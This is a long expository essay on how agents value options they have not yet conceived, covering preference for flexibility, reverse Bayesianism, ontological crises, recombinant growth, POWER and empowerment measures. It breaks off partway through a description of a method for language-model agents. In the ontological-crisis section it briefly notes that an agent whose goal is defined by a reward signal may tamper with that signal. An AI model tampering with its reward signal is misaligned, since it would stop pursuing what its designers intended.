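An agent may want to keep options open even if it cannot name the circumstances in which it would use them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how to infer such circumstances from the agent's choices. The agent first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. A diner who knows what they will want values a menu only for its best dish. But some diners prefer a restaurant that serves both salad and steak to any that serves only one of them, and no single ranking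 of the dishes can explain this preference.

Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumes that if an addition brings nothing to a menu, it brings nothing to any larger menu either. An agent whose preferences satisfy these conditions chooses as if it valued each menu M by

$$V(M)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in M}u_s(x)$$

Each s is a subjective state, a way the agent's tastes might turn out, and u_s gives the value of each item in that state. Two states are enough for the diner. In one, steak is worth 1 and salad 0, and in the other the values are reversed. The menu with both dishes is then worth 2, and each single-dish menu is worth 1. If adding fish to salad and steak makes the menu no better, fish cannot be the sole favourite in any state. The analysis therefore produces the states, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

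Different sets of states can fit the same choices in Kreps's model. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) removed most of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries. They treat the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and they also allow for agents who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might.

An agent can still overlook a state. If the diner would pay nothing extra to have salad on the menu, yet often orders it when it is there, the diner may have failed to foresee wanting it. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver combine choices of menus with choices from menus to show when the states behind them match and when the agent has missed some. This gives an observer a behavioural test for unawareness.

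Kreps's method requires a list of the options that can appear on a menu, though not a list of reasons for valuing them. An agent therefore cannot include a windmill it has never imagined. It can include "a year in the workshop", and the method then shows how much the agent values that year compared with other items, but not where the value comes from.

### Making room for a new possibility

Once the agent has thought of a windmill, it needs a probability for it, and this probability must come from somewhere. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that it should come proportionally from all the old possibilities. For any two of these, A and B, with probabilities P before the discovery and P⁺ after it,

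$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

Suppose an agent believes that a year in the workshop will produce a boat with probability 0.6, a cart with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.1. It then realises that the year might produce a windmill instead, and gives that a probability of 0.2. The other three outcomes share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportions as before, so their probabilities become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

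Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery should not change which of two plans the agent prefers if the plans differ only in what happens in the old states. They define a state by which consequence each act would lead to, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence gives nine states, the four old ones and five new ones. Adding a third act instead gives eight, because each old state splits in two, and the rule then keeps the ratios between the pairs' total probabilities.

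The rule doesn't determine the probability of the windmill, which could as easily have been 0.01 or 0.9. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's initial probabilities come from either. The parallel is fair, but an agent needs that probability to decide whether to go to the workshop.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that learning of a new possibility should sometimes change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to the two being just good friends, although you were already aware of both possibilities. Similarly, learning of special relativity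 changed how likely physicists thought it was that everyone would measure the same speed of light, compared with the speed varying with the observer's motion.

The third example involves a finer description of old possibilities. You expect a foreign film to be either a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language matters too. You know the cinema's owner prefers films with simple language, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

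Steele and Stefánsson find it ad hoc to defend the rule by saying that "the speed of light is the same for everyone" means something different after Einstein, so that no old probability has really changed. They are right, because this defence would protect the rule from any counterexample. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. That helps when a discovery refutes something, but not in the surprise party case, because thinking of the party refutes nothing. The rule is reasonable when the new possibility has no bearing on how likely the old ones are relative to each other, but important inventions often do have a bearing on this. For example, someone who thinks of a windmill should also reconsider whether the windy ridge or the sheltered valley will have the larger town in fifty years.

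Before an agent discovers an option, it can only include a placeholder for it. Steele and Stefánsson add a column to the decision table for whatever the agent suspects it has left out, which they call a subjective catch-all, and give it a probability and a value like any other event. People do this when they go to a film festival hoping to find a genre they have never heard of. In Steele and Stefánsson's main case, a policy-maker considers cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose the events she can describe have a total probability of 0.95 and an average gain of 10, and she fears that the remaining 0.05 would bring an average loss of 300. The plan's expected value is 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so she rejects it, although she would favour it in every event she can describe.

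The numbers in such a column must come from experience with similar situations. New technologies have often had consequences that nobody foresaw, so an agent can reasonably expect more of them without knowing what they will be. Estimating how good or bad they will be is much harder.

### Goals that lose their terms

A discovery can also leave an agent unsure what its goal means. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, designers build an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to those atoms. De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal into the new model.

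The idea is to match each state x of the new model with the old states y that it most resembles. The match is a set of probabilities φ(y | x), and the value of a new state is the average value of its old counterparts:

$$U_{\text{new}}(x)=\sum_{y}\varphi(y\mid x)\,U_{\text{old}}(y)$$

De Blanc chooses φ, together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model predicts the other's observations and movements as closely as possible. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end with the corresponding old end and split the middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and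 every other square is worth 0, as one would hope.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and movements to stay the same. In addition, a fifth square is a familiar kind of addition, like a second boat.

Because the formula averages the values of old states, no invention can be worth more to the agent than the best old state. If the old model contained only boats and carts, the agent will value a windmill as some mixture of boats and carts. It may still want the windmill, but only as a quicker way to get something it already valued.

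One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these don't change when the agent's model does. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent whose goal is defined by a signal may tamper with that signal.

### Is searching useful for most goals?

Searching is useful for most goals only if the agent is patient enough, the chance of discovery is high enough and the goal is likely to value what the agent finds. A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose the agent's best listed option pays r per step forever. Each step of searching means forgoing r and also costs c, for materials such as timber. A search succeeds with probability p per step. Let G be the average amount per step by which the discovery beats the listed option, counting discoveries that are worse as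 zero, since the agent can ignore them. If there is only one thing to find, another step of searching is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,p\,G\;>\;r+c$$

The left-hand side is the expected gain over all later steps, and the right-hand side is what the agent gives up now. To count goals, let r be a uniform draw between 0 and 1, let the agent expect the discovery's reward to be another such draw, and set c to zero. G is then (1 − r)²/2. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent searches if r is below about 0.64, and so for 64% of goals. The share varies widely with patience and the chance of discovery:

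| Discount rate γ | Searches if p = 0.1 | Searches if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 64% | 27% |
| 0.999 | 87% | 64% |

An agent that already has good options has less reason to search. With three listed options instead of one, the 64% falls to 26%, because the best of three is more often good enough to keep.

If the chance of discovery shrinks with each try, an agent may start searching but soon stop. With γ = 0.99, r = 0.6 and chances of 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 on the first three tries, the agent gives up if its first two tries fail. The chance that at least one of those two succeeds is 1 in 3. An agent that doesn't suspect anything is missing never starts searching, because it takes p to be zero.

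If the agent can search without giving anything up, for instance by thinking while it works, no goal in this model gives it a reason not to search. This agrees with Tarsney's result about inclusion and has the same exception for discoveries that others can copy and use against the agent.

The percentages in the table depend most on the assumption that a discovery is as likely to be valuable as a listed option. This assumption fails for an agent that translates its goal by de Blanc's method. If such an agent can already settle in the best state of its old model, G is zero, and it has no reason to look for anything new, however patient it is.

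## How much is each further option worth?

The hundredth option is worth much less than the second, even if each new option is as likely to be valuable as the existing ones. An agent that can settle in only one final state gains from a new option only if it is better than all the others. The number of options can therefore grow much faster than their combined value to the agent.

### The best of n options

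Suppose an agent has n options, and the value of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that one option is worth at most x. All n are then worth at most x with probability F(x) to the power n, and if values are never negative, the expected value of the best option is

$$E_n=\int_0^\infty \big(1-F(x)^n\big)\,dx$$

For uniform draws between 0 and 1, the integral gives n/(n + 1), the formula used earlier for the workshop.

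If the values of options follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that an option is worth more than x is e^(−x), and the best of n options has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, the nth harmonic number. The same sum gives the expected longest lifetime among n light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution. A bulb that is still burning is as good as new, so the first of the n bulbs fails after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on. The last bulb to fail has the longest lifetime, which is the sum of these waits.

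Very large values are much more common in a Pareto distribution. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the chance of a value above x is 1/x², so multiplying x by ten divides that chance by only a hundred. The expected best of n options is 2/1 × 4/3 × 6/5 × … × 2n/(2n − 1), which is close to √(πn) when n is large.

| Options | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
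| 10 | 0.91 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| Gain from the 100th option | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In all three cases, the hundredth option has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. When it is the best, it improves on the previous best by an average of about 0.01 for uniform draws, 1 for exponential draws and 8.9 for Pareto draws.

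Suppose the agent must decide in advance how many options to create, and each one subtracts 0.01 from its payoff. It should create 9 if option values are uniform, about 100 if they are exponential and about 7,850 if they are Pareto. Making the deduction a hundred times smaller multiplies these numbers by roughly 10, 100 and 10,000, respectively.

### Goals with a ceiling

POWER can never exceed the expected reward of the best state on the whole list. Turner and colleagues show that a state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to any state in one step with certainty, and can stay wherever it goes. They define POWER only for bounded rewards, which guarantees that the average exists. (With a Pareto exponent of 1 or less, even a single option has an infinite expected value.)

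If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that can immediately settle in any of ten states has a POWER of 0.91. Further inventions can add at most 0.09 in total.

The share of goals that favour the larger branch does not measure how much its extra options are worth. In the earlier comparison of 100 final states with 200, two thirds of the rankings favoured the larger branch, but it raised the expected best reward by only 0.005 because rewards were uniform. With exponential or Pareto rewards, the same share would favour it, but the gain would be 0.69 or 7.3, respectively. If taking the larger branch carried a penalty of 0.1, nearly every agent with uniform rewards would take the smaller one. With exponential rewards, 64% of agents would still take the larger branch, and with Pareto rewards the penalty would make almost no difference.

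A goal is bounded if there is a limit to how well any outcome can satisfy it. Keeping a room at 20 degrees and proving a particular theorem are bounded goals, because the agent has nothing more to gain once it succeeds. Having as much money or as many descendants as possible is a goal with no such limit in principle. A finite universe would impose a limit, but it could be too far off to affect the value of the first few thousand inventions.

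The same inventions can produce all three columns of the table, depending on how the agent values them. For example, the amount of grain x that different mill designs grind in a day might follow the Pareto distribution above. An agent that values a mill at x is in the Pareto case. If each doubling of output is worth the same to the agent, so that it values a mill at 2 ln x, its values are exponentially distributed. If a modest amount of grain nearly satisfies it, and it values a mill at 1 − 1/x², its values are uniformly distributed. All three agents rank the mills identically, but they differ greatly in how much they can expect to gain from inventing more mills after the tenth.

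An agent whose goal has a ceiling can still have good reason to keep inventing for a long time. Suppose it wants to cure a disease, and each new drug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A hundred drugs give it a 10% chance of success, and a thousand give it 63%. Further invention becomes almost worthless only once the agent has, or very probably has, something close to the best possible outcome. Even then a small gain remains, so the agent will still take an invention that has no downside.

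### Recombining components

Inventors often make new things by combining old ones. If any selection from N components counts as an option, there are 2^N − 1 options, because each component is either in or out and the empty selection doesn't count. Suppose again that each combination's value is an independent draw.

| Components | Combinations | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
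| 5 | 31 | 0.97 | 4.03 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.999 | 7.51 | 56.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.999999 | 14.44 | 1,815 |

Each further component roughly doubles the number of combinations. This halves the distance between the expected best and 1 in the uniform case, adds about 0.69 to the expected best in the exponential case, and multiplies it by about 1.41 in the Pareto case.

Economists have used the recombination of ideas to explain economic growth. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared inventors to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Possible combinations soon become so numerous that growth depends on how fast people can turn them into something usable. This would explain why growth need not keep accelerating. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, notes that output per person has grown at a very steady rate for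 a century, and explains this with Weitzman's assumption that ideas also require research effort.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the combinations a larger role. In this model, researchers evaluate every recipe that N ingredients allow, and the economy uses the best one. If N grows by 2% a year and the productivity of recipes is exponentially distributed, the economy's productivity also grows by 2% a year in the long run. With a normal distribution, whose extremes are rarer, it grows by 1%. With a Pareto distribution, growth would keep accelerating. Kortum's earlier model produced steady growth from Pareto draws because the number of draws grew only exponentially, far more slowly than the number of combinations in Jones's model.

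Steady growth requires only a constant number of improvements each year if draws are Pareto, because the improvements are large, but it requires more and more of them if draws are exponential, because they are small. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted Kortum's model, but 186,000 in 2019. Jones takes the increase as evidence for exponential draws, while acknowledging that changes in patent law make the figures hard to compare. The evidence also concerns productivity, and as the mills show, the same improvements may have a different distribution of value depending on an agent's goal.

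Jones argues that researchers can cope with so many recipes because they can discard bad ideas quickly, as chess grandmasters ignore most lines of play. This is a reply to the economist George Akerlof, who once asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) finds that far fewer combinations of technologies appear in US patents than are possible. The value of creating options therefore depends heavily on how well an agent can tell which ones deserve attention.

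### Why the explosion comes late

In these calculations, N increases at a rate that the modeller chooses. But inventions can themselves serve as components, as the telephone did for the smartphone, so the number of components can feed its own growth. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple equation for this process. TAP stands for Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible:

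$$M_{t+1}=(1-\mu)M_t+\alpha_2\binom{M_t}{2}+\alpha_3\binom{M_t}{3}+\cdots+\alpha_{M_t}\binom{M_t}{M_t}$$

M_t is the number of different things that exist at step t. A fraction μ of them disappears at each step because they go extinct or people stop using them. Each remaining term covers combinations of a different size. For example, the binomial coefficient in the second term is the number of pairs of existing things, and α_2 is the fraction of those pairs that yield something new. The last term covers the single combination that uses everything.

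If every combination works and nothing disappears, a world that starts with two things has three after one step, because only one pair is available. Three things allow three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. Seven things allow 120 combinations, which brings it to 127, and the next step gives about 10^38. These totals count some things more than once, because the original pair produces the same new thing again at every step. Counting each thing only once gives 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17, which is still very fast growth.

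When combinations rarely work, growth is much slower at first. Suppose α is 0.01 for combinations of every size. Starting from two things, it takes about 52 steps to get a third, about 16 more to get a fourth, and six or seven more to get a fifth. The total passes ten billion at step 85. Cortês and colleagues explain that each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can replace a component in any earlier one. Each wait is therefore at most half as long as the one before, and all the waits add up to a finite time.

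Losses only delay the explosion unless they are large enough to stop the process altogether. If the collection starts with two things and α = 0.01, it dies out when μ is above 0.005. The explosion happens at step 167 when μ = 0.004, and at step 686 when μ = 0.004999. Making large combinations harder to achieve also delays the explosion without preventing it.

*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) shows that growth that starts out explosive can become linear if old inventions gradually drop out of use as components. It is doubtful that real technologies age this way. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas which found that new patents still draw on more than 80% of all the technologies ever developed.

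A long plateau followed by a sudden rise resembles the history of tools, which changed very slowly for most of the 2.6 million years since the first stone scrapers. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) proposes a random version of the equation to explain this pattern. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) fits related curves to world population, economic output and US patents. These fits are weak evidence for the mechanism, because many other processes also accelerate.

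The plateau makes it hard to forecast an agent's options from its past record. In one variant, where new things can also arise by modifying a single existing one, growth is exponential before it explodes. Cortês and colleagues found that the exponential phase gives almost no warning of the explosion.

*Biocosmology*, by Cortês and colleagues, proposes the equation as a model of a state space that expands as life evolves. It lets the number of possibilities grow without anyone naming them, but it doesn't give their values. The same increase in options could therefore be nearly worthless to one agent and immensely valuable to another, depending on how those values are distributed. When the number of options rises from 127 to 10^38, the expected value of the best one rises from 0.992 to almost exactly 1 if values are uniform, from 5.4 to 89 if they are exponential, and from 20 to about 2 × 10^19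 if they are Pareto.

### Which component should come next?

Most combinations in the real world don't work, so some components open up many more options than others. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) measured this for 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. They define a component's usefulness as the number of products that contain it and that one can make with the components one has.

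An ingredient's usefulness changes as the collection grows. With 127 of the 381 ingredients, a cook can make 89 recipes with cocoa and 43 with cayenne. With all 381, there are 4,801 recipes with cocoa and 7,950 with cayenne. Cayenne overtakes cocoa because its recipes are longer, averaging 10.6 ingredients compared with 7.2, and a kitchen with few ingredients usually lacks something that a long recipe needs.

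Fink and colleagues prove an exact rule for this. Let ū(n, c) be the average number of products with c components that include a given component, taken over all possible collections of n components that contain it. Then

$$\bar u(n,c)\,\frac{n}{\binom{n}{c}}$$

stays the same as n changes. In a large collection, ū(n, c) therefore grows roughly as n to the power c − 1. Tripling the number of ingredients triples the number of two-ingredient recipes that contain cocoa, but multiplies the number of eight-ingredient recipes by about 2,187.

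A cook can use the rule to forecast usefulness from the small kitchen alone. If x is the factor by which the kitchen grows, the forecasts are

$$\text{cocoa: } 6+22x+37x^2+16x^3+8x^4$$

$$\text{cayenne: } 2+x+18x^2+12x^3+8x^4+x^5+x^7$$

Each coefficient is the number of recipes of one length that the cook can already make. The curves cross when the kitchen has about 250 ingredients, and at x = 3 they give 1,485 recipes for cocoa and 3,569 for cayenne. The forecast ranks the two ingredients correctly, but both figures are less than half the true ones. The cayenne figure also depends heavily on the last term, which contributes 2,187 of the 3,569 recipes but represents a single eight-ingredient recipe in the small kitchen.

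A short-sighted strategy adds whichever component is most useful now, and a far-sighted strategy adds the one that will be most useful later. For letters, the two hardly differ, because letters that are useful in a small set are also useful in a large one. For ingredients, the short-sighted strategy allows about twice as many recipes at first but about half as many later. For software, it leads by a factor of about ten before falling behind. The far-sighted strategy is therefore better when components differ widely in how many others they need and the agent can wait. An observer who counts only current options could easily miss that an agent is preparing to have many more.

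Fink and colleagues count products without valuing them. They argue that maximising the number of products is a proxy for maximising "any reasonable property of them". This claim is too strong. It may hold for a restaurant that wants a varied menu, but if a cook wants one good dinner and recipe quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the best of the small kitchen's 597 recipes already has an expected quality of 0.998, so more recipes would add almost nothing. Fink and colleagues also fix the recipe book in advance, so new components can make more of the listed products reachable but can't add products to the book.

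### Options that resemble one another

The main weakness of the best-of-n figures is that they treat options as independent draws, which real options rarely are. If a hundred options fall into ten families, and options within a family are equally valuable, the agent in effect has ten draws. The expected value of its best option is then 0.91 instead of 0.99 in the uniform case, and 5.7 instead of 17.7 in the Pareto case.

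Combinations are especially likely to resemble one another, because two chosen at random share about half of their components. Suppose a combination is worth the sum of its parts, and each part's value is a Pareto draw with a mean of 2. The best combination that can be made from 20 components uses all of them and is worth 40 on average. The figure was 1,815 when the million or so combinations were independent draws. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later work, though he expects the results to hold if the correlation fades quickly, which it may not do with so much overlap.

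Dependence between attempts can also make improvements more frequent. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. If attempts were independent draws, the expected number of records would grow logarithmically, from 5.2 in the first 100 attempts to 9.8 in the first 10,000. In all nine fields, records accumulated faster than this, but more slowly than in proportion to the number of attempts.

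Yin and Wang explain the pattern with a model in which some attempts start afresh and others change one component of the best solution so far. After an improvement, the innovator moves on to another component, where progress is easier again. The number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n, so it is about fifty times larger at 10,000 attempts than at 100. An agent that builds on its own inventions may therefore keep finding improvements long after they would be rare under the independent model. But many of those improvements may be tiny, and if the agent's goal has an upper bound, no number of them can take it past that bound.

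## Can an agent's power be measured without listing states?

Counting options, or valuing the best of them, requires a list of them. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, starts instead from what an agent can do and sense. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani motivate the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people say yes at once, without comparing all the ways their lives might go with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that people have a general preference for being prepared, and they treat empowerment as a measure of how prepared an agent is.

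### Control measured in bits

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel and measures the most an observer could learn about the agent's action from the sensor reading that follows. Suppose a robot can push a crate north, south, east or west, and a camera shows where the crate ends up. With four distinct results, the robot can send any of four messages, which is 2 bits. If walls stop the crate from moving north or east, those two pushes look the same, and the three distinct results give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If there are no walls and a tool lets the robot land the crate upright or upside down, there are eight distinct results. Each doubling of the number of distinct results adds one bit, so the robot then has 3 bits.

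*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula, for an agent in state s that takes an action A with the result S′:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied the results are, and the second measures how uncertain they remain once we know the action. The maximum over all ways of mixing the actions is the channel's capacity. Suppose the crate goes where the robot pushes it half the time, and slides in a direction chosen at random from all four the other half. The crate then goes the intended way with probability 5/8, and empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.45. If the direction is always random, the results are just as varied, but empowerment is zero because we can't infer anything about the robot's action from the crate's position.

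Empowerment can also be measured over several steps. The agent then chooses a sequence of actions, and only the final result counts. At the river, an agent looking one step ahead can stay on the near bank or build the bridge, which gives 1 bit. Once the bridge exists, the agent can stay or go to any of three meadows, which gives 2 bits. An agent looking two steps ahead has five possible results before building (2.32 bits) and four afterwards (2 bits). Building the bridge therefore raises one-step empowerment but lowers two-step empowerment. Similarly, building raised POWER for an impatient agent and lowered it for a patient one.

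Measuring empowerment doesn't require describing the possible results in advance, but it still depends on fixed lists of actions and sensor readings. With eight possible readings, an agent's empowerment can never exceed 3 bits, however many things it learns to build, and two inventions that produce the same reading count as one. The tool in the crate example counts only if the modeller's list includes the four extra actions it makes possible. Salge and colleagues point out that because empowerment is always measured in bits, one can compare an organism's empowerment before and after it gains a new sensor or limb. The same comparison can capture an invention that adds a new kind of action or sense, provided someone updates the lists and measures again.

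### Control an agent has and control it uses

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment. *Potential* empowerment is the most control an agent could exert from where it stands, while *effective* empowerment is the control its actual behaviour exerts. In the paper's example, a hiker on a peak has high potential empowerment because several trails lead down, and gains effective empowerment by taking different trails on different occasions. A robot that always pushes the crate north has 2 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment.

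Potential empowerment depends on the state, the actions and the workings of the world, not on the agent's policy. Discovering that a screwdriver can wedge a door therefore adds nothing to it, because the agent could have wedged the door all along. Effective empowerment can rise once the agent starts using the screwdriver this way. Salge and colleagues also distinguish an agent's true empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on its model of the world. In the terms used earlier, a newly conceived option changes the estimate and may change effective empowerment, while potential empowerment includes only options that have come within the horizon.

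Turner and colleagues' POWER has the same problem, because it is calculated from the optimal policy even when the agent doesn't know that policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery number, yet nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached only by one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that has found the three easy states has 3/4, and one that knows all five has 5/6. The agent's power therefore rises as it discovers states, even though the environment stays the same, but whoever calculates that power must still know all five states.

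Definitions of empowerment also differ in whether the agent can react to what happens. The original uses fixed sequences of actions, whereas Ji and colleagues use policies that can react. Suppose a light turns red or green at random, and a gate then opens if the agent presses the button of the same colour. If the final sensor shows only the gate, an agent that must pick its button before the light comes on has no empowerment, because the gate opens half the time either way. An agent that can react has 1 bit, because it can open the gate by pressing the matching button or keep it shut by pressing the other.

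Ji and colleagues also give an example in which the agent can use a tool. In a small grid, a key at the top of a hallway gives access to squares the agent otherwise can't enter. An agent that seeks states with high potential empowerment fetches the key and then walks to the middle of the enlarged area. The measure can account for the key because the model included the locked squares from the start.

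### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER because empowerment gives odd answers in some simple environments. One difficulty is that empowerment depends on the choice of horizon. Suppose an agent starts at a crossroads with a house at the end of each of four lanes, and has to move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four houses, so the empowerment of the crossroads is 2 bits. After an even number it can only be back at the crossroads, so the empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the crossroads converges to 0.65 as the agent becomes more patient.

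Empowerment also considers only where the agent is at one moment. Suppose a traveller has lunch in one of two towns and then settles at one of two inns. In one country, each town has a road to a different inn, and in another, both towns have roads to both inns. In either country, the traveller has two possible positions after one or more steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But the traveller can always combine the better lunch with the better inn only in the second country. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5, the traveller's POWER is about 0.62 in the first country and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring control over whole histories instead of single moments could fix this problem with empowerment.

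Ji and colleagues found that empowerment and expected reward can rank two places differently when an agent's actions are unreliable. Suppose an agent in one place can reach either of two final states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. In another place, it can aim at any of three final states, but it hits its target only 85% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two. Its empowerment is lower in the second place, at about 0.83 bits, but with rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, its expected reward is higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.67. Ji and colleagues also prove that in a finite environment where each state's reward is an independent normal draw, an agent's empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward from its best skill. Because this is only a minimum, it doesn't show which of two places is better.

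### Twenty bits from a pebble

When outcomes vary continuously, an agent can have very high empowerment without being able to do anything that matters. Suppose a robot can place a pebble anywhere along a one-millimetre line. If its sensor can distinguish a thousand positions, this ability adds almost 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for the crate tool. With a million positions, it adds almost 20 bits.

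Ji and colleagues prove a general version. If an agent can jump from its starting state to any of K others and stay there, its potential empowerment is γ log K, which grows without limit as K does. This holds even if all K states are arbitrarily close together, in which case the agent's choice among them makes almost no difference to how well it does under any reward that changes smoothly with position. Real sensors have limited precision, which keeps empowerment finite in practice, but a sharper camera could still raise it by more than a windmill would.

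Experimenters deal with this by choosing which variables count toward an agent's power, and that choice can determine the result. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained a simulated ant in a closed arena with a ball. When all 42 variables counted, including the ant's joint angles, it walked to the middle, from where it could go in any direction. When only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball. For Craftax-Classic, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, they counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. They excluded hunger because an agent with full control over it would be able to starve itself, and they did not want to reward that.

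With this choice, a new pickaxe registers because the inventory has a place for it, but a house registers only through the materials used to build it. A simpler score in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) has a similar limit, since an item that is valuable in itself but leads to nothing further scores zero. Agents in that study combine items to make others, and they score each item by how many different items it can help produce, or zero if they already own it. They revise their estimates as they discover what combinations produce.

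### Using only actions and observations

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define empowerment without mentioning states at all. An agent and its environment exchange symbols, actions in one direction and observations in the other, from two finite sets that they call the interface. The measure is the directed information from actions to observations, maximised over the agents under consideration. For n steps this is

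$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};O_i\mid O_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures the information that the actions up to step i give about observation i, beyond what the earlier observations gave. A light that alternates between on and off regardless of what the agent does contributes nothing. Abel and colleagues extend the formula so that the actions can come from one stretch of time and the observations from another.

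The measure captures an invention if it changes how the agent's actions affect its observations, even if nobody had named it. Because the interface is finite, the pebble can't provide unlimited bits, though it can still provide many worthless ones. An invention that adds a symbol to the action or observation set changes the interface, so a before-and-after comparison again requires two measurements.

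Information also flows from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues call this the agent's plasticity, its capacity to be changed by what it observes. They prove that empowerment and plasticity limit each other over the same stretch of time. In their proof, the total information shared by the two streams equals the part flowing from actions to observations plus the part flowing from observations to actions. That total can't exceed what either stream can carry. With two actions and two observations, empowerment and plasticity therefore add up to at most 1 bit per step, so an agent with 1 bit per step of either has none of the other.

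The paper illustrates this limit with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, a coin toss determines whether the light is on, so the mouse can learn about the coin but has no control. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light, so the mouse has full control but learns nothing about the coin. The rooms between them mix the two. Under this limit, an agent can still alternate between periods of learning and control.

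An agent may still be able to be both powerful and inventive, because plasticity is a poor measure of inventiveness. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity because nothing it observes could have turned out otherwise, yet an agent can still discover a windmill there. Abel and colleagues suggest that measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs would avoid this result. Noise also raises plasticity. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, trained agents to maximise an approximation to plasticity. In an example with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger grid, the agent could cross a bridge into an orderly room or into one where every action moved it to a random square, and it chose the random room.

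### Language-model agents

When an agent reads and writes text, there are too many possible texts for anyone to count what could follow each action. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) use their method, EELMA, to estimate effective empowerment from records of what such agents did.

1. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two descriptions of the same position in a game then count as nearly the same observation.
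2. A neural network learns to pick out which later observation really followed the current one, from a batch that also contains observations from other runs.
3. A second network does the same but also sees the agent's action.
4. The average difference between the two networks' scores estimates how much the action determined what came later.

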